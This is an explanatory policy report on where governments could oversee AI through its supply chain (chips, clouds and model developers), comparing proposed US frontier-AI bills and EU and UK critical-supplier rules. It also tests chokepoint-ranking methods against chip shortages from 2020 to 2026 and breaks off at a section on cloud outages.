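A major advantage of upstream cut sets is that they remain cut sets when the supply chain changes downstream. Suppose a new company buys chips from Designer 2 and rents them to Lab B. The two clouds are no longer a cut set, and neither are Designer 1 and Cloud 2, until the overseer adds the new company to each set. Foundry alone is still a cut set, and so are the two designers together. An overseer of clouds therefore has to notice every new one, while years can pass before a new foundry appears.

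### Chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for overseeing AI through its hardware. Someone can copy data or an algorithm in seconds without the owner noticing, but chips are physical. A large training run needs thousands of them, along with a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count how many a buyer has. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The paper discusses a registry in which producers and owners would record each sale and transfer of an advanced chip.

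Counting chips as they leave the factory is easier than tracking them afterwards. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about accelerators that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang denied knowing of the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed his earlier statement that NVIDIA had counted every chip it shipped to Megaspeed. Whoever is right, the dispute over the number at a Senate hearing suggests that overseers cannot yet rely on sales records.

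Location checks are meant to fill this gap. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns an answer signed with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and nothing can make it travel faster. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow answer proves very little, because slow equipment or an indirect cable can delay the answer from a nearby chip.

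The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported accelerators. That December, NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for data-centre owners, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. An optional check is useful to owners who want to prove compliance, but it gives an overseer much less information about those who decline to install it.

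Even a perfect check of a chip's location does not identify its user, who may be renting it from another continent. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 therefore applies to data centres and their customers as well as to chip exports.

Withholding chips also works slowly. With the steady replacement and five-year lifespan assumed earlier, a lab would still have 90% of its computing power after six months without deliveries. Losing 10% may be enough to make the lab fall behind competitors, but it would not stop a model already causing harm. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed controls on computing could threaten privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power in whoever runs them.

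### Clouds

A cloud provider knows which customers are using its accelerators, how many and for how long, because it bills them for that use. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do, and report certain large training runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could keep records for regulators, check what developers report and sometimes enforce the rules, mostly with information they already collect.

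The bill is enough to estimate the size of a training run:

operations = accelerators × seconds × operations per second × share of capacity used

Suppose a lab rents 25,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations per second, the lab would reach that threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The cloud provider would know from the first day that the lab had reserved enough accelerators to pass it, months before there was a finished model to test.

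This early warning is cloud providers' main contribution to oversight, and they can also act on it. A provider can suspend one customer's account within minutes without affecting its other customers, which no chipmaker can do with chips it has already sold.

The cloud records have gaps, though. In the toy network, Lab A rents from both clouds, so each cloud's records would show only half of the lab's computing, and someone would have to combine them to see the total. A bill also shows how much computing a customer used but not what it was for. The pattern of use gives some indication, since training tends to keep thousands of accelerators busy for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. But a customer that fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model may use so little computing that it looks like any small business.

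A fixed threshold also covers fewer models of a given ability over time. If better methods halve the computing needed for that ability each year, then after three years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, and the new model will fall below a threshold set at 10²⁶.

Some labs have no outside cloud provider. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Cen and colleagues note that one organisation can be a cloud provider, a model developer and a seller of applications at once. Requiring Google's cloud division to report on Google's AI lab might produce useful records, but they would not be independent.

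### Model developers

Finding out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires testing it, and the developer has the model first. Chipmakers and cloud providers cannot tell without such testing. Developers also know what they have tried to train a model to do, what went wrong, and how they use it inside the company before the public hears of it.

Three proposals before the US Congress rest on this argument. Hashim and colleagues compare Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a House Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One agency would then have both of the powers Farrell and Newman describe, gathering information and cutting off access.

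FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations to test models, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Testing before internal use matters if the danger comes from a model that helps to build its successor, since such a model could have serious effects even if nobody outside the company had access to it.

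The bills also differ on how much the government decides in advance. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would require models to meet government standards and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An earlier text of Trahan's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

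SAFE also applies further up the supply chain. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow or what inputs developers use. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

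None of the three is law. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. An earlier bipartisan bill, which focuses on emergencies, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

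The executive branch has begun overseeing frontier models without waiting for Congress. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of President Trump, argues that the White House already decides which standards these models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them, without explicit authority in law. In June 2026, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw public access. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe MONITOR as a formal version of what the administration does now. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

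So the government can already stop a model at the developer, but it is less certain whether it can judge which models to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint for federal testing, observes that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases. It counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than private assessors, an industry that does not yet exist. The small number of labs makes this plausible, though five labs can release many models in a year, and each new version may need fresh tests.

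Developers have a stronger motive than chipmakers to describe a model favourably, because their revenue depends on releasing it. Evaluators inside the company would reduce this problem, but they could do nothing about developers that are abroad or unknown to the government, or about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Comparing the layers

| | Chips | Clouds | Model developers |
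|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly all new accelerators, but not those already sold | Rented computing, but not a lab's own data centres | Known labs in the government's jurisdiction |
| Information | Number, first buyer and perhaps location | Customer, amount and timing of computing | Abilities of the model and how the lab uses it |
| Time needed to stop a lab or model | Months or years | Minutes to days | Minutes for an API; impossible for downloaded copies |
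| Precision | One buyer or country, unless someone resells the chips | One customer | One model, or even one feature |
| Side effects | Shortages for other users of the same chips | Everything the customer runs stops | Users of that model lose it |

Chip, cloud and model oversight suit different tasks. A government that fears a secret project needs chip or cloud records, because it cannot send evaluators to a lab it doesn't know about. If it already knows the lab and is worried about a particular model, chip records will be of almost no use. If a lab that rents its computing disobeys an order, its cloud provider can enforce the order.

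Developers therefore offer the most information, and chips offer the widest coverage. Clouds come second on both, so an overseer with limited staff might prefer this one adequate source to two that each miss something important. The layers can also be used to check one another. SAFE's limits on inputs would be hard to enforce if CAISI had to rely on the developer's own report of how much computing it used. If a lab reported 5 × 10²⁵ operations but its cloud providers had billed it for 10²⁶, CAISI would know to ask about the unreported half.

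This kind of check requires someone to assign responsibility across several companies. Cen and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce an AI system, and that mapping their relationships can show where regulators should intervene. The proposed bills mostly assign responsibility to the developer. This approach is simple, and the developer usually has the most control over how a model behaves, but it leaves cloud providers with little reason to share their valuable records.

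### How financial regulators choose critical suppliers

Financial regulators in Europe already designate certain technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their aim is resilience rather than AI safety, but they have had to solve the same problem of deciding which nodes matter.

The European Union's rules come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three EU financial authorities collected these registers, assessed which providers were critical, and gave those providers a chance to object before making the final decision.

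Under DORA, regulators assess a provider on four criteria: how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. These criteria overlap with all three approaches in the earlier sections. Considering the effect of a failure resembles removing a node from a model, weighting important customers resembles PageRank with the arrows reversed, and market shares and switching times help measure how hard a provider is to replace. Regulators combine the criteria by judgement rather than with a single formula.

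The resulting list has 19 providers, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

| Main business | Providers on the EU list |
|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Data centres and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange |
| Technology services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
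| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, London Stock Exchange Group |

The UK has designated only four critical third parties: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury designates providers, generally on the regulators' recommendation, and can do so only if a disruption to a provider's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators consider how essential the services are, how many firms depend on the provider, and other factors such as whether those firms could switch.

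All four British designations are also on the European list, which is some evidence that the two processes measure something real. Both could instead be selecting the most famous names, but the EU list also includes Colt, a network operator that few bank customers have heard of, which makes this less likely.

HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) recounts that a Bank of England committee had been monitoring the risk of relying on a few providers since 2017, and warned in 2021 that this reliance could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. The first designations came five years after that warning. If Congress began creating a system to oversee AI suppliers today and moved at the same pace, the system would start work in the early 2030s.

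Both systems give regulators far more power to examine providers than to cut off their customers. EU overseers can demand information from a provider, inspect it, recommend changes, and fine it if it refuses to cooperate with an inspection. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a provider, but they cannot order the provider to drop a customer. In the UK, the FCA stresses that oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms and does not amount to authorising the provider.

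Corporate structure also limits legal authority. Many firms on the EU list are there through their European subsidiaries (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*). Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control this gives EU regulators over the American parent companies. If the software and the engineers who repair it are in the United States, regulators with authority over an office in Ireland or Luxembourg may find a problem but lack the power to get it fixed.

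No specialist AI lab is on either list. That may soon change in the EU, where officials said on 2 December 2026 that dedicated AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the European Central Bank had published research on the financial sector's reliance on a small number of AI providers. It found that banks can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a bank that uses a model to detect fraud and an asset manager that uses the same model to choose investments are both exposed if the model fails.

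The financial lists also omit chipmakers, which is reasonable for their purpose because installed chips would keep banks' services running long after TSMC stopped production. The lists are good guides to which failures would hurt banks immediately, but they were not designed to show who could stop the growth of AI.

The registers might be the most useful part to copy. Cen and colleagues had to reconstruct contracts from press releases, while the EU requires customers to list their contracts. Similar registers from AI labs and clouds would let a regulator find hidden shared suppliers, such as the foundry in the toy network. The companies would have to disclose commercially sensitive information, but only to the regulator.

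### Fewer suppliers or more

Regulators who worry about resilience usually want customers to have more suppliers. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and take on the risk that either fails to pay. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that those in the EU are under pressure to use more than one cloud. Each added cloud provider, like the third cloud considered earlier, is another company for an overseer to watch.

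Suppose each cloud has a 95% chance of keeping accurate records, independently of the others. With two clouds, the chance that all the records are accurate is 90%. With seven clouds of equal size, it is 70%. On average, inaccurate records cover 5% of computing in both cases. Having more clouds therefore doesn't hurt an overseer who wants a rough estimate of how much computing the industry uses, but it does hurt one who is searching for a single dangerous project, because the project could be in whichever cloud has inaccurate records.

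The effect on denial is larger, because a government that wants to cut off a lab with two cloud providers needs both to cooperate. This helps protect the lab if the government is acting unfairly, but it puts everyone else at greater risk if the lab is dangerous.

Oversight and resilience conflict less when they apply to different layers. The two designers remain a cut set however many clouds are added, so a government that tracks chips can let customers use any number of clouds. Developers can also run the same model on several clouds without making it harder for evaluators to test. Record-keeping rules that apply automatically to every provider above a certain size would help too, since large new clouds would also have to keep records.

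The conflict is hardest to avoid in chip production. A second foundry as good as TSMC's would do more for resilience than any number of extra clouds, and it would raise the smallest cut set between Lithography and the labs from one node to two. An overseer would have to ask one more company for sales figures. For a government that wants to deny chips to someone, the new foundry's location matters more than its existence. The same officials can still refuse supply if both foundries are in one country. If the new one is elsewhere, Farrell and Newman would expect the two governments to have to cooperate, and either could then supply a customer that the other had refused.

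## Which method would have foreseen the chip shortages

Shortages since 2020 offer a rough test of centrality, supplier counts and loss estimates. For each shortage, one can reconstruct which suppliers each method would have ranked near the top beforehand and compare that list with what happened. Nobody had published such lists before most of these events, and some of the rankings used here came out years later. The cases include three events that caused alarm but little harm, because a method that warns about everything is of little use.

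### Thirteen million missing cars

In 2021, carmakers built over 9.5 million fewer vehicles than planned because they couldn't get enough chips, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023). They lost another 3 million in 2022 and 524,000 in the first half of 2023, bringing the total to about 13 million. The firm estimated these losses by comparing carmakers' announcements with the production it had expected.

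Losses on this scale had several causes. During the pandemic, people bought more of nearly everything that contains chips, while fires, winter storms and lockdowns closed factories. S&P Global Mobility notes that earlier shortages had usually involved one type of part or one supplier, but this time virtually all suppliers were short at once. The wait between ordering a chip and receiving it grew from three or four months to a year or more.

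In September 2021, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked chipmakers and their customers about the chip shortage, and more than 150 companies replied. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021. If a foreign factory closes for three weeks, a customer with 40 days of stock can keep producing, but one with 5 days of stock has to stop for 16 days.

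The figure describes the worst cases rather than typical stocks. It covers 160 components that companies had named as especially hard to buy (Electronic Design, *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*). It also comes from only 25 chip users (Knight, *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*).

The companies named a lack of factory capacity as the main bottleneck. Chip factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since the spring of 2020, and median demand for the scarce chips was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. This can cause a shortage even if every factory keeps working. For example, if factories go from 90% to 100% of capacity, their output rises by 11%. If demand rises by 17%, buyers still get 5% less than they want. The shortage of cars can be larger than the shortage of chips, because a car that lacks one essential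 chip can't leave the factory.

Most of the scarce chips were cheap, old designs, such as the microcontrollers that run a car's brakes or windows. S&P Global Mobility estimates that all the chips in an average car cost about $500 in 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce cites an estimate that carmakers lost more than $210 billion in revenue in 2021 by building nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected, which is over $26,000 per missing car.

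Counting suppliers would not have foreseen the shortage of basic car chips, because many firms make them and they would have scored low as chokepoints. Lin's list of chokepoints uses data from around 2021, the worst year of the shortage. It includes chip-design software, where American firms had 96% of the market, and tools for lithography, deposition and etching. Centrality does no better, since the eight bottlenecks that Graham and colleagues found include no specialist in car chips. TSMC, which ranks first, makes some, but knowing that TSMC was important would not have led anyone to expect a shortage of decades-old designs.

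Ford's model comes closest to foreseeing the chip shortages, since its results had already placed cheap, standardised parts among the company's largest risks. But it removes one site at a time and lets the other sites make up the lost supply, which they couldn't do in 2021. Ford ran short of chips along with its competitors, and by January 2022 it had announced a partnership with the foundry GlobalFoundries to help meet its future demand.

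### A fire in one corner of a factory

On 19 March 2021, during an already severe shortage, a copper-plating machine caught fire at the Naka factory of Renesas, a large Japanese maker of microcontrollers. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021), the fire burned 600 square metres, about 5% of the clean room on one floor, and 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building. But production stopped throughout the building, at a cost of about 17 billion yen a month, because the undamaged upper floor couldn't finish any chips without the lower one.

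Renesas published its forecasts during the repair, so we can compare them with the results. The table combines the company's first announcement with its *UPDATE 6* (2021) and *UPDATE 10* (2021).

| Milestone | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production restarts | Within a month | 17 April, after 29 days, at just under 10% of capacity |
| Production returns to normal | End of May | 24 June, after 97 days |
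| Shipments return to normal | About 100 days after the fire | Third week of July, after about 120 days (expected in late June) |

The forecasts were slightly optimistic, as suppliers' forecasts tend to be, but still useful. Even a customer with 40 days of stock, the normal level in 2019, would have run out long before shipments recovered unless it could get the same chips elsewhere.

Finding another source took time. Two days after the fire, Renesas said that it or outside foundries could in principle make about two-thirds of the building's products elsewhere, but that factories were too busy to take on all of this work immediately. A month later, it expected other factories to cover 98% of two months' output of the products that could be moved. That didn't get a carmaker with five days of stock through the first weeks.

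Someone who had studied only market concentration might have worried about the wrong part of the repair, replacing the copper-plating machines. In Lin's data, Applied Materials and Lam Research have the entire market for electrochemical coating tools, which include these machines. But four of Renesas's seven plating machines had survived, and within a month the company had arranged for 17 of the 23 affected machines of all kinds to arrive by the end of April. It also found that it could return to full capacity without replacing four of the other six.

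A map or count of companies would probably not have identified Naka, because either would count Renesas once, whether it made a product in one building or five. Ford's approach would have identified Naka if the carmaker knew which of its chips came from that building. Many carmakers didn't know, and the U.S. Department of Commerce reports that chip buyers don't always know where their chips originate.

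### Chips that cost less than a dollar

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, makes simple parts such as transistors and diodes. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government restricted the company's major decisions, and on 4 October China restricted exports of Nexperia's Chinese-made chips, Just Auto reports. On 9 October, Nexperia told carmakers and their suppliers that it could no longer fully guarantee deliveries, according to the German carmakers' association, VDA (2025). Evertiq (2025) reported that only about 30% of Nexperia's packaging and distribution took place outside China.

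Tom's Hardware reports that Nexperia's chips typically cost less than a dollar each and go into car parts ranging from airbag controllers to window switches. Nexperia had only about 5% of the world market for this kind of car chip by revenue, but a much higher share by number of chips. S&P Global Mobility lists Infineon, STMicroelectronics, ON Semiconductor, ROHM and Renesas as alternative suppliers.

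A supplier count based on revenue would therefore have missed Nexperia almost completely, because a 5% share adds 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 points to the HHI, out of a possible 10,000.

The alternatives were also less convenient than the list suggests. S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* says that each Nexperia part is fairly easy to replace, but that a buyer is unlikely to find one supplier for all of them. The buyer has to find one firm for diodes, perhaps another for transistors, and so on, and then get each part approved.

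On 16 October, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, said it expected stocks of Nexperia chips to last only a few weeks, while approving new suppliers and increasing their production would take several months (European Rubber Journal, *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*). If "a few weeks" means three and "several months" means four, a carmaker without other options faces a gap of about 14 weeks.

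Twelve days later, Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico. CDG News (2025) obtained a memo to dealers that put the effect on North American production at about 110,000 vehicles. SemiMedia reported that Honda expected the chip shortage to cost it about 150 billion yen in operating profit that financial year, which is nearly 1.4 million yen for each of those vehicles.

The Mexican plant was due to restart in the week of 21 November, after shipments from China resumed (LexisNexis, 2025). In December, Honda announced further stoppages in Japan because of the shortage of Nexperia chips (Gülen, 2025). According to the distributor IBS Electronics, three of Honda's Chinese plants then stayed closed until 19 January 2026 for lack of chips, although Honda did not directly blame Nexperia.

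The shortage lasted partly because Nexperia's Chinese operations package wafers from Europe. After China eased its export restrictions, ACEA warned that chips would remain scarce while wafers could not reach China. Anyone who had counted only the places where Nexperia's chips were finished would have missed this second dependence, on European wafers.

Other companies coped better. Daily Sabah reports that the French parts maker Valeo quickly found alternatives for 95% of the affected volume. It also cites Deutsche Bank analysts who forecast a 10% fall in German car production, or 30% in the worst case. The difference between Valeo and Honda suggests that the harm depended at least as much on each buyer's preparations as on Nexperia's market position.

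Under ESRI's rule for replacing suppliers, if Nexperia has 5% of the market, competitors would replace all but 5/95, or about 5%, of its deliveries. Honda's loss of 110,000 vehicles was about 3% of the 3.62 million it had expected to sell worldwide that year, so the rule's estimate was not far off. But such a small predicted loss would have put Nexperia far from the top of the list, and the rule could not have predicted that one plant would close for weeks.

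Centrality is harder to judge. Nexperia's type of chip is on nearly every circuit board in a car, according to S&P Global Mobility, so the company might have had a high degree in a detailed map of car parts, but probably not in a map of the chip industry alone.

### Neon and quartz

Some lithography machines (not the EUV ones) use neon in their lasers. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian firms, Ingas and Cryoin, supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, according to an estimate Reuters published the following month. Both stopped production. Neon prices rose steeply, but no large chipmaker is known to have halted production for lack of neon.

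Chipmakers had enough neon in stock to carry them through the first months. A jump in neon prices after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 had already led several companies to find suppliers outside Ukraine or reduce the amount of neon their lasers used. Producers in China and South Korea then expanded. In October 2022, SK Hynix said it was buying about 40% of its neon from South Korean producers.

The second alarm was over quartz from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, and most of the world's supply of this quartz comes from mines there owned by Sibelco and The Quartz Corp. In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the town and cut off its power, and both companies stopped work. But the mines had only minor damage, and Sibelco was restarting production about two weeks later. The Quartz Corp said at the time that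 it and its customers had enough stock to prevent a shortage in the short or medium term.

Supplier counts would have put both neon and quartz near the top of the list. Ukraine's share of neon alone gives a country score of at least 2,500. Under ESRI's replacement rule, losing both Ukrainian firms at once would halve the output of every chipmaker that needed neon and bought it in the usual proportions. Comparing how long a stoppage lasts with how long stocks last gives a better answer for quartz, because a two-week stoppage causes no loss if customers have several months of stock.

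Spruce Pine still matters, and the warning about its mines may still be right even though it was wrong about this storm. If the storm had destroyed the processing plants and rebuilding had taken two years, the same stocks would have been far too small. Neon is better evidence against relying on supplier counts, because the Ukrainian producers were out of action for much longer and other suppliers replaced them.

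### Helium in 2026

The most recent test involves helium, which carries heat away from wafers during production. The physicist Moses Chan says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much.

On 2 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes shut Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, removing about 30% of the world's helium supply. Helium consultant Phil Kornbluth thought the outage would become more serious for gas distributors after about two weeks, Tom's Hardware reported. After more strikes later that month, QatarGas said the damage would take years to repair and would cut its annual helium exports by 14% (Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz kept most of Qatar's remaining helium from reaching customers.

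Taiwan looked extremely exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Qatar's share alone gives an HHI of 7,744, compared with 2,116 for the earlier share. Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts* estimates that 69% of Taiwan's helium came from Gulf countries in 2024.

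Under ESRI's replacement rule, if 30% of the world market is gone, competitors cannot replace 30/70, or 43%, of the missing deliveries. A Taiwanese chipmaker that bought 88% of its helium from Qatar would therefore lose 38% of its supply. With the 69% figure, it would lose 30%. If helium is essential, the rule predicts that the chipmaker's output falls by the same percentage, which can be compared with the actual result.

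After ten weeks, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found that the helium disruption had no measurable effect on chip sales or production. GlobalFoundries expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point. TSMC forecast in October that its 2026 revenue would grow by about 44%, according to *台积电法说会* (张), an account of its earnings call.

Recycling explains part of this. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. If a factory recovers 80%, it has to buy only a fifth of what it uses, so a tank that would otherwise last one month lasts five. At 90%, the tank lasts ten months. TSMC also had large stocks and contracts with several suppliers. Its chief financial officer said in April, "We source from multiple suppliers in different regions" (Daily Sabah, 2026).

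The recycled helium gave buyers time to find new sources. The United States and Canada together already produced more helium than Qatar, and by July Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each getting more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). This happened even though Russia and China temporarily restricted their helium exports.

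DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July. Chipmakers could afford the increase more easily than most buyers, so laboratories and other users may have borne more of the shortage. The Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* had warned of meaningful constraints on chip production if the disruption lasted through the summer. It did last, but in November a chemist who spoke to Marketplace still had not heard of any company closing a plant. The most serious problem Marketplace reported at a chipmaker was that one of Polar Semiconductor's three helium suppliers was limiting deliveries to the Minnesota company.

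In October, the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) quotes Assistant Secretary Audrey Robertson as saying that helium "could be a single point of failure". Qatar has not been a single point of failure for advanced chipmakers so far. But buyers in East Asia now depend heavily on the United States instead, and an interruption to US supply would leave them with fewer other suppliers.

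### Too much demand for AI chips

Like the car-chip shortage, the shortage of AI memory and packaging does not come from a supplier's failure. TSMC and the three memory makers have all been producing at record levels, and their customers want more. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS packaging and its two newest generations of logic chips were still in short supply in September 2026.

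New chip capacity is slow to build. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said that developing a new chip technology, building the factories and reaching high-volume production takes five to seven years. Copying an existing process is faster but still takes years. 张 reports that TSMC announced another factory for its 3-nanometre chips in October 2026 and expects it to begin mass production in the first half of 2028.

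The harm is also harder to measure than it was for cars. Carmakers had production plans, so analysts could count the missing vehicles. AI companies have bought more accelerators every year during the shortage, and nobody knows exactly how many they would have bought without it. Some of the harm has fallen on other industries. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer electronics and other price-sensitive markets.

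Supplier counts such as the HHI would have pointed to memory and packaging, which both have high scores. But EUV lithography scores higher than either, and TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it arranges its equipment purchases well in advance. The HHI also would not have shown when the shortage would spread. AI designers used only a small part of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but by September 2026 TSMC's newest logic was scarce too, though its market share had not changed much.

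Centrality gets half the answer, because Graham and colleagues' ranking puts TSMC first but leaves Samsung and Micron far down.

A loss estimate would also have identified TSMC and SK Hynix, because removing either would stop a large share of accelerator production. To predict a shortage while everyone is still working, though, the analyst has to add demand to the model:

share of orders unfilled = 1 − min(logic, memory, packaging) / demand

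with a minimum of zero. In the earlier example, the industry had logic dies and packaging for 100 accelerators and memory for 70. If customers want 70, there is no shortage. If demand doubles to 140, half of the orders go unfilled, although every supplier is working normally. Losing the smallest memory maker would leave 21% of orders unfilled in the first case and 61% in the second.

This changes the mathematics only slightly, but the analyst now has to forecast demand, which is a large change in practice. The change would have helped with the two largest shortages here, neither of which began with the loss of one supplier.

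### Hits, misses and false alarms

The table below scores each method on the seven cases. Where serious harm occurred, a method scores a hit if an analyst using it would have ranked the right supplier or production step near the top of a list beforehand, and a miss if that supplier or step would have been far down or absent. Where little harm followed, a high ranking is a false alarm and a low one is "no warning".

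| Case | What happened | Centrality | Supplier count | Loss estimate using time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car chips, 2020–2023 | About 13 million vehicles not built | Miss | Miss | Partial hit |
| Renesas fire, 2021 | About four months until normal shipments | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Nexperia, 2025 | About 110,000 Honda vehicles affected in North America | Unclear | Miss | Hit |
| AI memory and packaging, to late 2026 | Demand well above capacity | Partial hit | Hit | Hit |
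| Neon, 2022 | Higher prices; no known halt at a large chipmaker | No warning | False alarm | No warning, if the analyst knew about stocks and other sources |
| Quartz, 2024 | Mines stopped for about two weeks; stocks were sufficient | No warning | False alarm | No warning |
| Helium, 2026 | Higher prices and some rationing; no known plant closures | No warning | False alarm | Unclear |

The last column uses Ford's approach of comparing recovery times with survival times. ESRI would get the same scores as the supplier count, because it also relies on market shares.

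Centrality produces no false alarms, but this is little evidence that the method works. Small firms that supply cheap inputs have few recorded links, so they score low whether or not anyone can replace them. A centrality ranking would also have given no warning if the Spruce Pine plants had been destroyed.

Supplier counts have the worst record, with one hit, three misses and three false alarms. They are good at finding inputs that come from few places, but in these cases buyers had stocked or could replace most of those inputs. The parts that stopped car production came from many suppliers.

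Loss estimates that include time do best, but the comparison favours them because it assumes the analyst knew how long repairs would take and how much stock customers had. Companies published most of those figures only during or after the events. Nexperia is the main exception, because ACEA gave both figures before Honda's Mexican plant stopped. For helium, an analyst who compared years of repairs with months of stock would have wrongly predicted a disaster unless they also counted American helium and TSMC's recycling.

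These scores are the author's judgement, made knowing how each case ended, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them. The sample is also biased because the cases became famous either for doing great damage or because many people expected them to, so it leaves out minor failures that nobody outside the industry heard about. Three of the four harmful cases come from the car industry, which needs large numbers of cheap chips, whereas an AI accelerator needs a few very expensive components.

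For a fair test, analysts would have to publish their rankings in advance, with a date and a definition of serious harm, and then score them against every later disruption, including minor ones. The rankings would also have to beat a simple alternative, such as a list of the largest suppliers or a random selection. In Ford's model, for example, about 9% of the sites were high-impact, so random picks would be right about 9% of the time.

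## What cloud outages show about dependence

Cloud outages are better documented than chip shortages, because large providers publish post-mortems that detail what failed and why. Outages also leave customers almost no time to react, because nobody can stockpile a cloud service.

Four big outages in 2025 began at Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Each started with a small software fault in a part of the company that few customers had reason to think about. None involved a fire or flood.

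### An empty entry in an address book

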